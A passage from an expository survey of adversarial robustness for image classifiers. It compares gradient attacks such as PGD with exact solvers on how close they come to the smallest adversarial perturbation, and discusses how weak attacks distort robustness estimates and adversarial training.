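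That network had been trained to have a good LP bound, which makes the exact problem easier to solve than it is for an ordinary network. Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver, MIPVerify, also produced the adversarial images that all stopped working when Bu and colleagues converted them to 8-bit. A solver can therefore beat PGD on the continuous problem and still produce a worse 8-bit attack.

### Comparing the smallest perturbations

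Error rates don't show how close an attack came to succeeding. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) instead measured how much larger an attack's perturbation was than the smallest possible one. They used a network with three layers of 24 hidden units, which classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly, and a second version trained on PGD attacks. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. They then used Reluplex to search for smaller perturbations, narrowing the range until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

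The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished. The last column is the average of the individual percentage reductions, which can be much larger than the reduction in the average size.

| Network | Norm | Cases finished, of 90 | Average size, attack | Average size, exact | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
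| Trained on PGD attacks | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained on PGD attacks | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because Reluplex finished so few of its cases. On the ordinary network, the ℓ∞ difference of 0.004 is about one grey level. This would matter little to an attacker limited to whole levels, but it might matter to a defender who wants to know the exact limit of a network's robustness.

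Some failures were much larger than the averages. In many cases, the exact perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. For one image of a 9 on the network trained on PGD attacks, the reductions ranged from 21% to 47%. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for other labels of the same image.

Carlini and colleagues attribute these failures to local optima. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the exact solution, gradient descent converged to that solution, but random moves from the original image did not help much. This suggests that few nearby starting points lead to the best solution, and that random restarts will not always help an attack find it.

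They nevertheless took the average results as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are close to the best possible. Gowal and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their missed attack and argued for formal verification. Both positions can be reasonable, because an attack can find perturbations that are on average within 12% of the smallest possible size and still fail on a particular image, especially when the budget is only slightly larger than the smallest perturbation that works.

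Most of the comparisons with integer entries lack an exact optimum. In one exception, which involves deleting data points, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that a simple ranking had found the minimum number of deletions for one regression.

### Why results from small networks may not carry over

The cases an exact solver finishes are not a random sample. On Carlini and colleagues' ordinary network, the attack's average ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.042 in the finished cases but 0.063 over all 90 cases. The exact comparison therefore covers mostly images close to a decision boundary, and the attack may have been closer to or further from the optimum on the others.

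The choice of network introduces a similar bias. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note that Tjeng and colleagues' solver is fast for networks trained with an LP relaxation and much slower for ordinary ones. Networks that are easy to solve may also have smoother losses, which would make gradient attacks look better than they are on other networks. Or such training may leave only rare, isolated adversarial examples, which would make gradient attacks look worse.

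Larger networks and inputs could also either widen or narrow the gap. A larger network divides the allowed set into more linear regions, and more pixels allow more interactions, so there may be more local optima. But a large network may have many perturbations that do nearly as much damage as the worst one, and an attack needs to find only one of them. The similar losses that Mądry and colleagues found from 100,000 starting points fit this second possibility, but they don't rule out a better optimum that none of those starting points led to.

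Salman and colleagues compared PGD's upper bound on the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the decision with a proven lower bound from a relaxation, using larger networks. The upper bound was typically 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound, but the ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained with an LP relaxation. They used only ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 because solving the tightest LP relaxation took so much computation.

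The smallest perturbation could lie anywhere between the two bounds, so a factor of 5 between them does not mean that PGD's perturbation was five times too large. The relaxation probably accounts for much of the gap. On very small networks, Weng and colleagues' fast bounds were already two to three times smaller than the exact values, while Carlini and colleagues' attack was only about 12% above them. But those figures come from different networks and attacks, so we can't conclude from them that the same holds for larger networks.

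A stronger attack can prove that a weaker one fell short without finding the exact optimum. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, used this approach on networks with up to 2.8 million neurons. Their attack searches the regions in which a ReLU network is linear, one at a time:

1. Find a perturbation that changes the network's decision.
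2. Within the linear region around it, compute the smallest perturbation that still changes the decision. This is a convex problem.
3. Pick random points near the best perturbation so far, skip any in regions already checked, and repeat step 2 in the new regions.

Checking every region would give the exact answer, but there are too many, so the attack stops after 400 or 500. An earlier version found ℓ2 perturbations up to 9% smaller than those of two established attacks on networks with up to 10,000 neurons. On larger networks, Croce and colleagues found that PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack sometimes greatly overestimated robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, especially for networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and networks with proven guarantees. The true shortfall could be larger, since the new attack is not exact either.

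Researchers often test a new attack with different settings, and with more calls to the network, than the attacks it is supposed to beat. *AttackBench* (2024) makes the comparison fairer by giving every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes, and scores how close each attack's results come to the optimum. It also revealed programming problems that prevented many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all, so some of an attack's measured shortfall may come from its code rather than its method.

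For networks that exact solvers cannot handle, any score of this kind needs a substitute for the true optimum, such as the best perturbation that any attack has found. An attack can then receive a perfect score even if no attack found the true worst case. Such scores are useful for choosing an attack, but they cannot certify that a network is robust.

### How the shortfall distorts robustness estimates

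A missed attack always makes a network look more robust than it is. In Gowal and colleagues' MNIST test with ε = 0.4, the network's accuracy was 89.7% under PGD, but its true worst-case accuracy could be as low as 85.1%.

The error can also affect the ranking of defences. At ε = 0.3, a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method had an error rate of 3.7% under PGD, compared with 6.1% for the network that was easy to verify. The first network therefore ranks higher under PGD and may well be more robust, but the solver could prove no useful upper limit on its true error, which could be much higher. The second network's true error is proven to be no more than 8.1%.

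Comparisons between two networks are more reliable when an attack falls short by a similar proportion on both. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, 35 of the ℓ∞ cases finished on both the ordinary network and the one trained on PGD attacks. The attack's average perturbation was 4.3 times larger on the second network, and the exact average was 4.2 times larger. The attack therefore estimated the improvement almost correctly, even though it overestimated the robustness of each network.

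Liang and colleagues recommend running several attacks with different losses and norms, because each tends to find perturbations with a different pattern of changed pixels. They also prefer to estimate the smallest successful perturbation for each image instead of the error rate at one budget, because the error rate doesn't show whether an image is safe by a wide margin or a slightly larger budget would break it.

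### What weak attacks do to adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between running an attack and changing the network's parameters to lower the loss at the perturbation the attack found. Danskin's theorem shows that if the attack finds the true worst case, the gradient at that perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Liang and colleagues warn that a substantially suboptimal attack can give a misleading direction.

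The two-entry loss shows how this can happen. Let ε = 1 and suppose that training can adjust the strength k of the interaction in d₁ + 0.2d₂ − kd₁d₂. FGSM always returns (1, 1), where the loss rises by 1.2 − k, so training on FGSM keeps increasing k. Up to k = 0.2, this also reduces the true worst-case rise. Beyond that, the worst case is at (1, −1), where the rise is 0.8 + k, so increasing k further makes the model more vulnerable. At k = 1.2, the loss does not rise at FGSM's point, but the true worst-case rise is 2.

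Real networks can fail in a similar way. In the "catastrophic overfitting" that You and Lee describe, a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting the attacks used in training. Researchers use single-step attacks anyway because running PGD on every training image takes much longer. Proposed remedies include starting from better initial points, varying the step size and penalising networks whose gradients change direction between nearby points. The penalty is meant to keep the linearisation accurate, so that a single step finds a better perturbation.

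You and Lee keep the fast attack but change what the network minimises. If the attack moves the scores by a vector s, they replace the loss after the attack with

original loss + s·(gradient of the loss with respect to the scores) + ¼‖s‖₂².

Because the curvature with respect to the scores is at most ½, the formula is never lower than the actual loss after the attack. For example, suppose a model gives two labels equal scores, for a loss of 0.69, and the attack lowers the true label's score by 1 and raises the other by 1. The actual loss becomes 2.13, and the formula gives 2.19. Minimising the formula also discourages large changes in the scores, and You and Lee report that it significantly improved the robustness of existing fast methods. But the formula is an upper bound only for the perturbation that the attack found, so it gives no guarantee against one it missed.

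Training with PGD is more reliable, even though PGD is not exact. Carlini and colleagues found that it increased the smallest adversarial perturbation 4.2-fold on the images they solved, and this gain holds against every possible ℓ∞ attack on those images. An attack can therefore be good enough for training even when it is too weak to prove that the trained network is safe.

Gowal and colleagues replace the attack with interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer. They train the network to keep the resulting upper bound on the loss low. Calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. The bounds are loose for most networks, but training adapts the network until they become tight. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the bounds guaranteed an error of at most 8.21%, close to the MILP solver's 8.05%.

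Training for this guarantee made Gowal and colleagues' network considerably less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it misclassified 50.5% of unmodified images, compared with 20.3% for a network of the kind Mądry and colleagues trained. Its error under PGD was lower than that network's, at 65.2% compared with 76.0%. But under a shorter PGD attack, its error was 60.1%, compared with only 53.0% for the best published network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method.
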